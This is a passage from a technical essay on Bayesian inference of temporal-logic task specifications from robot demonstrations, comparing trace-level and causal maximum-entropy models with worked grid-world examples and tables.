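The result can fail when the observer assumes a value of p and never compares q with the observed rate. Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5 for φ and 0.9 for φ′, and only one of two demonstrations satisfies the rules. The relative likelihood is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 for φ and 1 for φ′, so the wider rule scores higher. This can happen only if the demonstrator satisfied φ′ less often than random action would.

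### When the winner is a list of the demonstrations

Suppose the demonstrations in the two-button world are ggg and ggr, and p is 0.9. The table compares four rules, each satisfied only by sequences that also satisfy the rule above it.

| Rule | Traces allowed | q | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "g at least once" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1.03 × 1.03 = 1.06 |
| "starts with g" | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 |
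| "starts with gg" | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 3.6 × 3.6 = 12.96 |
| "always g" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 7.2 × 0.114 = 0.82 |

The score rises as the rules become narrower, until "always g" excludes one of the demonstrations. The highest-scoring rule, "starts with gg", allows only ggg and ggr, the two traces the observer saw. This rule overfits because it treats every other trace as a failure.

In a larger world, the list outscores a sensible rule by far more. A calm grid allows 1,048,576 action sequences of ten steps. A list of five different ten-step demonstrations has a q of about 0.000005 and scores 60.7 nats at p = 0.9, while a sensible rule that random action satisfies 1 per cent of the time scores 22.5 nats. A robot that took the list as its task would count every other route to the charger as a failure, and on a new map it might be unable to succeed.

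Reward functions have the same weakness if the observer considers a large enough set of them. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that in a deterministic environment, a reward of 1 for each demonstrated path and 0 for everything else makes the demonstrations, and no other paths, look optimal.

### The argument that narrow rules deserve to win

There is, however, a good reason to prefer a narrow rule. Suppose someone has a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 in mind and draws 20, 70 and 90 from it at random, with replacement. The set might be the even numbers or the multiples of ten. There are 50 even numbers, so the probability of drawing these three from that set is 1/50³, or one in 125,000. There are ten multiples of ten, so the probability from that set is one in 1,000. The draw is therefore 125 times as likely from the multiples of ten. If the set were the even numbers, it would be a coincidence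 that every number drawn ended in zero.

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts call this the size principle. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that the maximum-entropy likelihood reduces to it when there are no chance events. Each trace that satisfies φ then has probability p divided by the number of such traces, so a specification that allows half as many traces makes each of them twice as likely.

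The size principle depends on how the examples came about. If someone had picked 20, 70 and 90 without regard to the set and then announced that all three belonged to it, the even numbers and the multiples of ten would explain the announcement equally well. Applied to demonstrations, the argument for the narrower of two rules needs these premises:

1. The demonstrator was trying to satisfy one of the candidate rules, and its behaviour is a result of the attempt.
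2. Apart from satisfying the rule, it had no preference among traces.
3. Each demonstration was a fresh attempt, independent of the others.
4. It would have been about equally competent at either rule.
5. The narrower rule was not much less plausible than the wider one to begin with.

If all of this holds, each demonstration that satisfies both rules multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower one by q′/q, and the observer should favour it accordingly. Overfitting is then temporary. Suppose that the true rule in the two-button world is "starts with g". Half of the traces that satisfy it start with gg, so the chance that m successful demonstrations all do so is 1/2^m. After ten successes, at least one has almost certainly violated the stricter rule "starts with gg". Each success also multiplies the odds of the true rule over the looser rule "g at least once" by 1.75, which gives a factor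 of about 270 after ten.

The assumption of equal competence matters least. Narrow rules are usually harder to satisfy, but a drop in competence from 0.95 to 0.7 only multiplies the narrower rule's score by 0.74 per success, and a modest reduction in q outweighs that. Fixing the rationality λ instead of p limits the preference for narrow rules but doesn't reverse it. On a calm grid, the factor for a success becomes e^λ / (q·e^λ + 1 − q), which still rises as q falls but never exceeds e^λ. Vazquez-Chanlatte's experiments with automata used λ = 10 for every specification, which would cap the gain on such a grid at 10 nats per demonstration, whereas fixing p sets no cap.

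### Habits, maps and luck

Real demonstrators prefer some ways of satisfying a rule to others. Most people who want a robot to reach a charger will send it there by a short route. Suppose that random action reaches the charger within ten steps with probability 0.1 and within six steps with probability 0.02. A person who always goes straight there satisfies both "arrive within ten steps" and "arrive within six steps". Each demonstration favours the stricter deadline over the looser one by a factor of 5, which compounds to 3,125 after five demonstrations, even though the person never intended the stricter deadline. The model assumes that a person without a deadline would dawdle as much as random action does, so short routes count as evidence of a deadline, and more demonstrations from the same person strengthen the error.

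Modelling time pressure as part of the environment partly corrects this error. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes the standard method, in which the episode may end at any step with probability 1 − γ, just as if later rewards were discounted by γ. Suppose that random action has probability 0.02 of first reaching the charger at each of steps six to ten, and let γ be 0.69, as in the lava example. The episode now usually ends before a late arrival can happen, so q falls to about 0.0059 for the looser rule and 0.0022 for the unwanted deadline, and their ratio falls from 5 to 2.7. After five demonstrations, the deadline is still about 150 times as likely as the looser rule, down from 3,125 times.

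In his automaton experiments, he instead removed blank tiles from the sequences the learner had to fit and merged repeated colours into one, which biased the search towards automata that do not count steps. This makes the learner unlikely to infer a false deadline, but it also makes real deadlines harder to find.

A rule may also have a low q because of the map's layout rather than because the rule itself is demanding. Suppose that the only brown tile is next to a distant charger, and that the demonstrator, who cares only about recharging, crosses it on every trip. Random action might satisfy "recharge" with probability 0.01 and "touch a brown tile" with probability 0.012. At p = 0.9, five demonstrations give the two rules 22.5 and 21.6 nats, so they appear to be strong evidence that the demonstrator wanted to dry off on the brown tile. The brown-tile rule scores this high only because the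 tile, like the charger, is far away. If the tile were beside the starting point and random action touched it 60 per cent of the time, the rule would score 2 nats. Demonstrations on a map where the brown tile and the charger are far apart would distinguish the two rules.

A specification can also fit the demonstrations by chance. If random action satisfies each of K candidates with probability q, the expected number that fit all of m random traces is K·q^m, even if the candidates overlap. With 930 candidates and q = 0.1, on average 93 will fit one random trace, 9.3 will fit two and 0.009 will fit five. Dozens of irrelevant specifications can therefore fit a single demonstration by chance, but it is unlikely that any will fit all five.

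That reassurance applies only to traces without a pattern. A purposeful demonstrator satisfies "arrive within six steps" every time, so more demonstrations never count against that rule. The number of candidate specifications also rises steeply with their complexity. In Vazquez-Chanlatte's example of six labelled sequences over three symbols, 12 two-state automata and 2,243 three-state automata classify every sequence correctly.

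### Limiting the candidates

The simplest defence is to keep the candidate set free of specifications that merely list traces. The 930 candidates in the drying experiment came from a small grammar that cannot express a list of five particular paths. Each candidate applies "historically" or "once" to a simple statement or to an implication between two simple statements, and a simple statement mentions at most two colours.

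The score still favours stricter specifications among the 930 candidates. One of them, "never touch water", is stricter than the drying rule, because a robot that never gets wet cannot recharge while wet. If all five demonstrations had stayed out of the water, "never touch water" would have scored higher than the drying rule. The method could therefore return the drying rule only if at least one demonstration entered the water.

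So a demonstrator has to show what the rule allows as well as what it requires. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares two teachers of this task. One does the task, perhaps twice, by starting near a charger and going straight there. The other gives one demonstration that includes the detour for drying and another that shows that the detour is optional. The second teacher's demonstrations rule out more of the stricter alternatives, but few people know which alternatives a learner is considering.

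Restricting the candidates also assumes that the right rule is among them. If it is not, the highest-scoring candidate will be some other rule that happens to fit the demonstrations and has a low q, and its score alone will not show that the right rule is missing.

### Charging for length

A prior can instead admit long rules and charge for them. It is convenient to count in bits here, with one bit equal to 0.69 nats. If every demonstration satisfies a rule before and after the observer adds a clause, and p stays the same, halving q earns one bit per demonstration. A clause that costs c bits must therefore divide q by at least 2^(c/m) to pay for itself. For a clause that costs ten bits, the break-even points are:

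| Demonstrations | Factor by which the clause must cut q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.07 |

With two demonstrations, the observer accepts only a clause that makes chance success much rarer, but with a hundred it accepts almost any clause that the demonstrations happen to satisfy. A prior should behave this way if the demonstrations are fair samples, since a clause that all hundred satisfy is probably part of the specification. However, it does little to stop the observer from mistaking a habit for a requirement. For example, the six-step deadline cuts q by a factor of 5, so with a penalty of ten bits the observer would adopt it after five demonstrations.

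Because the prior penalises long specifications, a list of the demonstrated traces can rank below "true" despite its higher score. Each move on the grid is a choice among four directions and takes two bits to write down, so a ten-step trace takes 20 bits and five traces take 100. The list scores 60.7 nats, or about 88 bits, which is less than its length. "True" scores zero but takes almost no bits to state, so it ranks higher. If the demonstrator repeats one path five times, however, the list has a single entry. It then takes only 20 bits to write down and scores 99 bits, since every repetition counts in full.

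The complexity penalty on a rule depends on the language used to express it. The drying rule as given earlier, H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)), has ten symbols. On a grid where each tile has one colour, the same traces satisfy H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow), which means that if the robot has touched water and has not been on brown since, it is not on yellow. This version has eight symbols and is the one that the grammar of 930 candidates can produce. If each symbol halves the prior, the choice of wording changes the odds by a factor of four, even though the rule is the same. Counting the states of the smallest automaton instead removes this ambiguity, but it heavily penalises some rules that have short formulas.

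In the founding papers, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first treated all candidates that pass the better-than-random test as equally plausible, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later made a prior over the candidate set an explicit part of the problem. Shah and colleagues had also used Bayesian priors, over conjunctions of formulas, in 2018. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte presents the nested-rule result as a warning that an observer who relies on the likelihood alone will overfit. His main remedy is the exponential size prior, and he adds that chance events in the environment also weaken the preference for narrow rules.

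The prior in his automaton experiments is weak. It penalises each bit in an automaton's encoding by 1/50 of a nat, so 50 extra bits lower the score by one nat. He chose this value to express the belief that the task would not take much more than 50 nats to describe, and he puts the correct automaton at about 40. The penalty needed to stop lists from raising the score is nearer 0.69 nats per bit, about 35 times as large. The experiments also had other restraints, including a procedure for proposing candidates that favoured small automata, so their results do not show that this prior is enough by itself.

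An observer also does not have to commit to the highest-scoring rule. With equal priors on the four rules in the two-button example, "starts with gg" has a posterior probability of 72 per cent. "Starts with g" and "g at least once" together have 24 per cent, and both allow grr. The observer should therefore give grr about a one-in-four chance of being acceptable, even though the highest-scoring rule forbids it.

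### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

The same bias towards strictness appears in constraint inference. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward and wants to find the hard constraints on its behaviour. A constraint forbids a state, an action or a feature of the environment. Without constraints, behaviour follows the exponential model of Ziebart and colleagues. Adding a constraint removes the traces that break it. If those traces had total probability d, each remaining trace becomes 1/(1 − d) times as likely.

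The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from expected behaviour without excluding a demonstration. In the earlier notation, 1 − d takes the place of q, and p equals 1 because Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect the constraint. They recognise that if any set of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the best one forbids everything the demonstrator did not do.

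However, the known reward helps with the problem of efficient demonstrators. Expected behaviour now consists mostly of short routes, so a deadline rules out little of it. If a demonstrator without a deadline would arrive within six steps 80 per cent of the time, the deadline gains a factor of only 1.25 per demonstration, or about 3 after five, compared with 3,125 when the baseline is random action. But the observer must know the reward in advance.

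Scobee and Sastry consider restricting the constraints to a library of plausible ones, or penalising large sets. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, so they add one constraint at a time rather than search them all. At each step their algorithm chooses the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the relative entropy between the demonstrations and the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. They prove that after two steps this greedy procedure removes at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove. The guarantee declines towards 63 per cent as more constraints are added.

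In tests on a 9-by-9 grid, the procedure inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false. A threshold of 0.1 worked well given enough demonstrations. Even with 100 demonstrations, the procedure missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. Preferring rules that are hard to satisfy by accident therefore leads an observer to overlook a real rule that people would seldom break anyway.

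In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and inferred three constraints that did not exist. With a lower threshold, the algorithm could have found the missing squares, at the risk of inferring more false constraints.

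Later work on constraints keeps the likelihood but differs in whether and how it penalises extra constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same uniform prior over constraint sets, which does not offset the likelihood's tendency to favour larger sets. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the goal as the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert's data. Minimising the set conflicts with best explaining the data, since a larger set usually explains the data better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective in which a weight α balances probability against the number of constraints. Choosing α raises the same question as choosing the penalty for a clause.

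### Learning from positive examples only

Methods that learn temporal formulas without a model of the demonstrator run the opposite risk. Neider and Roy's *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys methods that look for the smallest formula consistent with a set of examples. When all the examples are positive, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which permits everything. Only two of the twelve entries in the survey's comparison of methods learn from positive examples alone.

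One of the two, by Roy and colleagues, resembles the maximum-entropy approach. It limits formula size and looks for a formula that fits every example, such that no stricter formula within the limit also fits them all. Among the formulas within the limit that every demonstration satisfies, the one with the lowest q is such a solution, because random action would satisfy a stricter formula less often. But strictness cannot rank two rules when each allows a trace that the other forbids. In the two-button world, this is true of "starts with g" and "never r twice in a row", and the demonstrations ggg and ggr satisfy both. The likelihood can still compare them. At p = 0.9, "starts with g" has a relative likelihood of 3.24, and "never r twice in a row" has 2.07.

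The size limit restrains formula length, as a prior does in the Bayesian approach, but more abruptly. It treats all formulas below the limit as equally good and excludes any above it, however well they explain the data, whereas a prior allows strong evidence to justify a longer formula. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which learns from positive and negative examples, also sets a size limit and gives overfitting as one of the reasons.

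The preference for low q also allows an observer to learn from positive examples. A standard result in formal language theory is that no learner can be sure of identifying an arbitrary regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) from positive examples alone, because they never contradict a guess that is too broad. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that specification inference avoids this limit because its goal is a distribution of belief over languages rather than certainty about one. A rule that is too broad becomes less probable as the extra behaviour it permits fails to appear.

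Negative examples remove much of the difficulty where they are available. Neider and Roy warn that collecting them may be dangerous or impossible for systems such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices. They add that negative examples alone do not prevent overfitting, since a long enough formula can separate any two groups of traces by listing the points where they differ. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses a teacher who labels traces and answers questions in natural language. A question about a well-chosen trace can help distinguish a demonstrator's habit from a requirement. For example, if the teacher accepts a trace in which the robot recharges at step eight, that rules out the six-step deadline.

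## Environments with chance events and the causal-entropy model

The likelihood that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived assigns a probability to a complete trace, which contains both the demonstrator's actions and their outcomes. This causes no problem on a grid without chance events, but when there are chance events, making successful traces more probable also makes lucky outcomes more probable, even though the demonstrator can't control them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore replaced this model with one that changes only the probabilities of the demonstrator's choices and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

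### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose that an episode consists of a single choice. A safe action succeeds with probability 0.9 and a risky one with probability 0.1. Random action takes each half the time, so q = 0.5. Let λ be 5, which makes e^λ about 148.4. The trace-level model weights each trace by the chance of its outcome, multiplied by e^λ if it is a success:

| Trace | Weight | Probability |
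|---|---|---|
| safe, succeeds | 0.9 × 148.4 = 133.6 | 0.894 |
| safe, fails | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| risky, succeeds | 0.1 × 148.4 = 14.8 | 0.099 |
| risky, fails | 0.9 | 0.006 |

The modelled demonstrator takes the risky action 10.5 per cent of the time. It then succeeds 94 per cent of the time, although the environment fixes that chance at 10 per cent. Its overall success rate is 99.3 per cent, whereas the best possible policy, which always takes the safe action, succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. A real person who took the risky action as often as the model predicts would succeed 81.6 per cent of the time.

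This happens because the procedure that produces the distribution runs random episodes until one succeeds, discarding the failures, including those caused by bad luck. One in ten of the random episodes that succeed begins with the risky action, so the predicted frequency of that action never falls below 10 per cent, however large λ becomes.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the fault in terms of a penalty. The modelled agent picks its next state as well as its action, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. In the example, a success from the risky action is worth 5 and carries a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the agent gains by choosing it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the same optimism through the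 value the model assigns to an action, which is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. One very good outcome dominates such an average even if it is unlikely. The risky action's value is ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 2.76, while the probability-weighted average of 5 and 0 is 0.5.

### Causal entropy

The remedy of Ziebart and colleagues is to measure only the randomness of the actions, given what the agent could have known when it chose them. If S₁, S₂, … are the states and A₁, A₂, … the actions, the causal entropy over τ steps is

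H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Each term of the causal entropy is the uncertainty about one action given the earlier actions and the states up to that moment. Ordinary conditional entropy instead conditions on the whole state sequence, including later states. For example, a robot that chooses among four equally likely moves on a calm grid has a causal entropy of 2 bits per step. Its conditional entropy is close to zero, because someone who knows every tile it visited can infer nearly every move from the next tile.

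The entropy of the complete trace is also the wrong quantity to maximise. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's own transitions. Maximising it therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. Suppose one button always lights the same lamp, another lights one of two lamps with equal probability, and the demonstrator doesn't care which lamp comes on. Maximising trace entropy makes the three possible traces equally likely, which means pressing the second button two-thirds of the time, whereas maximising causal entropy means pressing each button half the time. The factor w(ξ) in the trace-level model removes this bias, but not the optimism about success.

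Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the policy with maximum causal entropy minimises a forecaster's worst-case log-loss, which is the average number of bits needed to record the actions. The forecaster must assign probabilities to each action before seeing what follows, and the worst case is over all behaviour that matches the known averages. The guarantee requires that the forecaster know the environment's transition probabilities and that the averages be correct.

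*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* keeps the maximum-causal-entropy principle as its model of the demonstrator, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to episodes that never end. The total causal entropy of such episodes can grow without limit, so the model maximises the average per step instead.

### The policy

The problem is now to find the policy π with the greatest causal entropy among those that satisfy φ with probability p. A Lagrange multiplier λ moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes the causal entropy plus λ times the probability of satisfying φ.

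The solution comes from working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last choice, let Q(a) be λ times the chance that action a leads to success. The policy should maximise

Σₐ π(a) · [Q(a) − ln π(a)]

Let V be ln Σₐ e^Q(a). The sum of the expected Q(a) and the entropy of π then equals V minus the relative entropy between π and the distribution e^(Q(a) − V). Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π(a) = e^(Q(a) − V), and it attains the maximum value, V. When the same calculation is applied to the previous choice, V serves as the reward for reaching this point.

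Writing h for the history so far and s for the present state, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia arrive at the following rules:

V(h) = λφ(h), at the end of the episode

Q(h, a) = Σₛ′ δ(s, a, s′) · V(h, a, s′)

V(h) = ln Σₐ exp Q(h, a), before the end

ln π(a | h) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The recursion averages over the environment's moves and takes a log-sum-exp over the demonstrator's. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two operations, but the equations are right.) Log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. With an ordinary maximum, the recursion would be Bellman's standard method for computing an optimal policy, so this version is called the "soft Bellman recursion". The policy depends on the history because the rule also depends on it.

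In the one-step example, Q is 4.5 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, so the safe action is e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the risky one.

| At λ = 5 | Trace-level model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the risky action | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Succeeds after taking it | 94.3% | 10% |
| Succeeds overall | 99.3% | 88.6% |

As λ grows, the causal demonstrator's use of the risky action falls towards zero and its success rate approaches the true maximum of 90 per cent. Levine shows that, at the same λ, the causal policy yields the distribution closest in relative entropy to the trace-level one among those that preserve the environment's transition probabilities.

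Over several steps, the recursion also accounts for whether a slip can be corrected. Suppose that a robot has two moves to reach a charger, with two actions available each time. If it first moves towards the charger, it slips with probability 0.1, and the alternative first move makes success impossible. If the robot can still reach the charger after slipping, by a different second move, then V after the first move is 5.01 whether or not it slips, so the risk of slipping doesn't lower Q for that move. If a slip makes success impossible, Q for the first move drops from 5.01 to 4.58. When the slip can be corrected, the model also predicts with probability 0.993 that a robot that has slipped will make the correcting move.

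Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved on a 4-by-4 grid, and each gained or lost by sharing a tile with the others. Each agent had its own probability of a move succeeding, from 0.2 to 1. After training on five sequences of 40 steps, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better than a model that weights whole traces and averages over future states. The agents' moves came from optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons, so the test supports the causal model for competent planners but is not evidence about people.

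### Finding the rationality

In the trace-level model, λ = logit(p) − logit(q). The causal model generally has no such formula, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia search for λ numerically. They can use bisection because the policy's success rate rises steadily with λ. Bisection starts with one value of λ that gives too low a success rate and one that gives too high a rate, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval containing the λ that gives the target rate.

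Suppose the target in the one-step example is p = 0.88. Starting from a rationality of λ = 1 and doubling gives success rates of 0.652, 0.766, 0.869 and 0.899, so the required λ lies between 4 and 8. Testing 6, 5 and 4.5 narrows it to between 4.5 and 5, and the solution is 4.58. The trace-level formula would give 1.99. The causal demonstrator needs more than twice that λ for the same success rate because it cannot make favorable chance events more likely.

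The doubling never ends if no policy can achieve the target success rate. A demonstrator who always takes the safe action will often succeed in five attempts out of five, which gives an observed rate of 1. No policy succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, so λ increases forever and the fitted policy approaches one that never takes the risky action. A single risky choice in the data would then have a probability near zero under the fitted policy. Ziebart and colleagues state that their theorem requires achievable averages, and note that averages from small samples are only approximate. They suggest letting the constraint hold within a small margin.

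Assuming a value of p does not avoid the difficulty, because the highest achievable p differs from rule to rule. With a slip probability of 1/32, ten moves in a row all take effect with probability 0.73, so a candidate rule that a single slip would break cannot have a competence of 0.9. Fixing λ for every candidate, as Vazquez-Chanlatte did in his automaton experiments, always yields a policy, but the assumed success rate then differs between candidates. The trace-level model does not have this problem, because it can reach any p below 1 by distorting the probabilities of chance events.

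### When the two models agree

On a calm grid, the two models are identical. Each action has one result, so Q at one step equals V at the next. Adding up Q − V along a trace then cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves

ln Pr(ξ) = λφ(ξ) − V(start)

This is the trace-level formula, with e^V(start) as the partition function Z. Gleave and Toyer give the same result for rewards in general.

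The models also agree when chance events never affect the prospects of success, as with the two lamps. They differ as soon as one outcome of an action has a higher V than another, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials then exceeds the plain average. The gap depends on λ as well as on the odds. If an otherwise certain success carries a 1-in-32 risk of disaster, the risk lowers its value in the causal model by λ/32, which is 0.16 nats at λ = 5 and 3.1 nats at λ = 100. In the trace-level model, the reduction never exceeds 0.032 nats. Rare slips can therefore matter a great deal if the demonstrator is very competent.

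The founding works slightly overstate where the older model and the causal-entropy model agree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say that the older model also suits agents who fix their actions in advance, but the two models disagree even about a demonstrator who has only one choice to make and so fits that description. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis tests for agreement by checking whether the causal entropy roughly equals the entropy of the actions given all past and future states. The robot moving at random on a calm grid fails this test even though the two models coincide there, because its causal entropy is 2 bits per step and the entropy of its actions given all states is almost zero. The causal entropy should be compared with the entropy of the complete trace instead.

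### Six demonstrations on a windy grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on an 8-by-8 grid where the robot slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task was to recharge within ten steps while avoiding lava and obeying the drying rule. Of six unlabelled demonstrations, five completed the task. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping left and could not dry off in time. The candidates were "true" and every combination of the three parts of the task, with p fitted to each rule's observed satisfaction rate. The scores are log relative likelihoods in nats:

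| Specification | Score |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The full task scores highest by 12 nats, a likelihood factor of about 160,000, even though one demonstration failed it and the observer did not know which one. The model predicts individual moves moderately well. The six demonstrations contain 60 moves, each with four options, so a model that predicted every move with certainty would score 83 nats. A score of 27 nats corresponds to giving the average move a probability of about 0.39, compared with 0.25 under random action.

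The effect of each part on the score depends on which other parts are present. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score by one nat, but adding it when the drying rule is already included raises the score by 12 nats. All the rules that include recharging score above zero. The three that only forbid something score below zero, since a robot that only had to obey prohibitions would have had no reason to cross the grid past lava and water.

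The test was also easy because every candidate specification was built from pieces of the correct one, and none listed the demonstrated traces or described an accidental habit.

### How a fitted model can do worse than random action

The causal model can have a negative score, such as −22, because fitting λ to match the success rate is not the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. This is surprising because random action corresponds to λ = 0, so one might expect fitting λ to improve on it. In the trace-level model, the score cannot be negative when p is set to the observed rate, because it is then a divergence.

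The recursion shows where the two come apart. In a windy environment, Q at one step no longer equals V at the next. Call the difference, V after the outcome minus Q before it, the luck of that step. It is positive when the wind spares the robot and negative when the wind harms it, and it averages zero over the environment's chances. The chance factors themselves cancel when the observer divides by the probability under random action. What remains, for one demonstration, is

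log relative likelihood = λφ(ξ) − B − total luck

B stands for V(start) − τ ln |A|, which is the same for every trace. Summed over m demonstrations with N successes, the first two terms come to λN − mB. Choosing λ so that the model's success rate equals N/m maximizes this sum, and since the sum is zero at λ = 0, it cannot be negative at the fitted value. A negative score must therefore come from luck, meaning that the demonstrators took risks that look unwise under the rule and had better outcomes than the odds predicted.

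Gleave and Toyer make the same point in general terms. Matching averages and maximising likelihood are equivalent if the outcomes in the data follow the true transition probabilities. This is a good approximation for a large set of demonstrations, but the outcomes in a small set may deviate from those probabilities.

In the safe-or-risky choice, suppose that two demonstrators take the safe action and succeed, and three take the risky one, of whom two succeed. The observed success rate is 0.8. To match it, the causal model must take the safe action with probability 0.875, which requires λ ≈ 2.43. Each safe choice is then 1.75 times as likely as under random action, and each risky choice 0.25 times as likely, so the log-likelihood ratio for all five choices is −3.0 nats. The first two terms contribute 1.6 nats to this total, and the demonstrators' luck subtracts 4.6. The demonstrators' results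 suggest that they were trying to succeed, but their choices do not, because most of them took the risky action.

This is probably why "avoid lava" scored so badly. The failed demonstration went wrong because the robot did not dry off in time. If all six robots stayed out of the lava, the observed rate was 1, which pushes λ towards its upper limit. At λ = 100, a move with a 1-in-32 risk of landing in lava is about 23 times less likely than an equally good move without the risk. A few such moves on the way to a charger would be enough to produce a score of −22. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do not report the fitted values of λ, so this explanation is a conjecture. An observer who chose λ by maximising the likelihood would never get a negative score, because they could always choose λ = 0.

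### A single failed demonstration

The difference between the models is greatest when a demonstration fails. In the safe-or-risky example at λ = 5, the relative likelihoods of the four traces are:

| Trace | Trace-level model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| safe, succeeds | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| safe, fails | 0.013 | 1.96 |
| risky, succeeds | 1.99 | 0.036 |
| risky, fails | 0.013 | 0.036 |

The trace-level values depend only on the outcome, while the causal values depend only on the choice. In longer episodes, outcomes also matter in the causal model because they determine the situation in which the demonstrator makes the next choice, but the model never penalizes the demonstrator for bad luck itself.

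Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both models on the robot that heads for a yellow tile but fails because of the wind. The episode had 15 steps, the slip probability was 1/32, and they fixed p at 0.9. The causal model gave the full task more than three times the relative likelihood of "avoid lava", "recharge" and "true". In the older, trace-level model, the log relative likelihoods were −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the full task. That model ranked all three rules below random action and put the full task last, although it was the correct one.

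This reversal follows necessarily from the closed form. A demonstration that violates a rule has relative likelihood (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p fixed, this rises with q, so the rules that random action satisfies most often score highest. The full task is stricter than either of its parts, so it has the lowest q and the lowest score. Any rule with q below p also scores less than "true", regardless of what the robot was visibly trying to do.

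The published figures fit this formula only as base-2 logarithms. At p = 0.9 the ratio is at least 0.1, and all three figures are below the natural logarithm of 0.1 (−2.30) but above its base-2 logarithm (−3.32). In base 2, they imply that random action satisfies "avoid lava" with probability 0.29, "recharge" with probability 0.11 and the full task with probability 0.10. The last two are nearly tied, so the full task's last place means little by itself. The model's serious fault is that when a demonstrator tries to satisfy a specification and fails, the failure counts as evidence against every specification.

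The causal result is also modest. It is a factor of three, or 1.1 nats, and a prior that halves with every extra symbol would cancel it after two symbols. Still, it came from a single demonstration in which the demonstrator never completed the task.

### Risk and the preference for small rules

Removing traces from a rule never lowers its trace-level score, provided that the demonstrations still satisfy it and succeed more often than random action would. In the causal model, removing traces can lower the score. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that the best rule has to make the demonstrator's actions look like the only good moves without making them look risky. Removing traces that begin with other actions makes the chosen action look necessary, but removing traces that follow from the chosen action makes it look risky, because some of its possible outcomes then count as failures.

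Suppose that a robot can reach a hut by a road or along a ledge. On the ledge it slips with probability 0.3, but it gets to the hut anyway. In the only demonstration, it takes the ledge and does not slip. At λ = 5, four rules that this demonstration satisfies have the following relative likelihoods:

| Rule | q | Trace-level model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reach the hut" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
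| "never slip" | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| "take the ledge" | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| "take the ledge and never slip" | 0.35 | 2.82 | 1.94 |

The trace-level score rises as q falls, and the rule that lists the one demonstrated trace scores highest. The causal model scores "never slip" below random action because a robot that had to avoid slipping would have taken the road. It also ranks "take the ledge" above the stricter rule that contains it.

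The windy-grid experiment appears to contain a real case. "Avoid lava and recharge" scored 4 and "recharge" scored 5, although the first rule is stricter. If the failed path never reached a charger, the same five demonstrations satisfy both rules, and the trace-level model could not have ranked the rules in this order.

However, this protection disappears on a calm grid, and it works mainly against rules that leave the demonstrator a safer alternative. "Never slip" allows the demonstrator to take the road, so choosing the ledge counts heavily against that rule. A list of demonstrated traces allows no alternative, and a competent demonstrator would accept the risk because every other action is certain to fail. At λ = 10, "take the ledge and never slip" scores 1.998 and "take the ledge" scores 2.000, so even in a windy environment the observer needs a prior to avoid choosing a list.

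## The cost of computing the partition function

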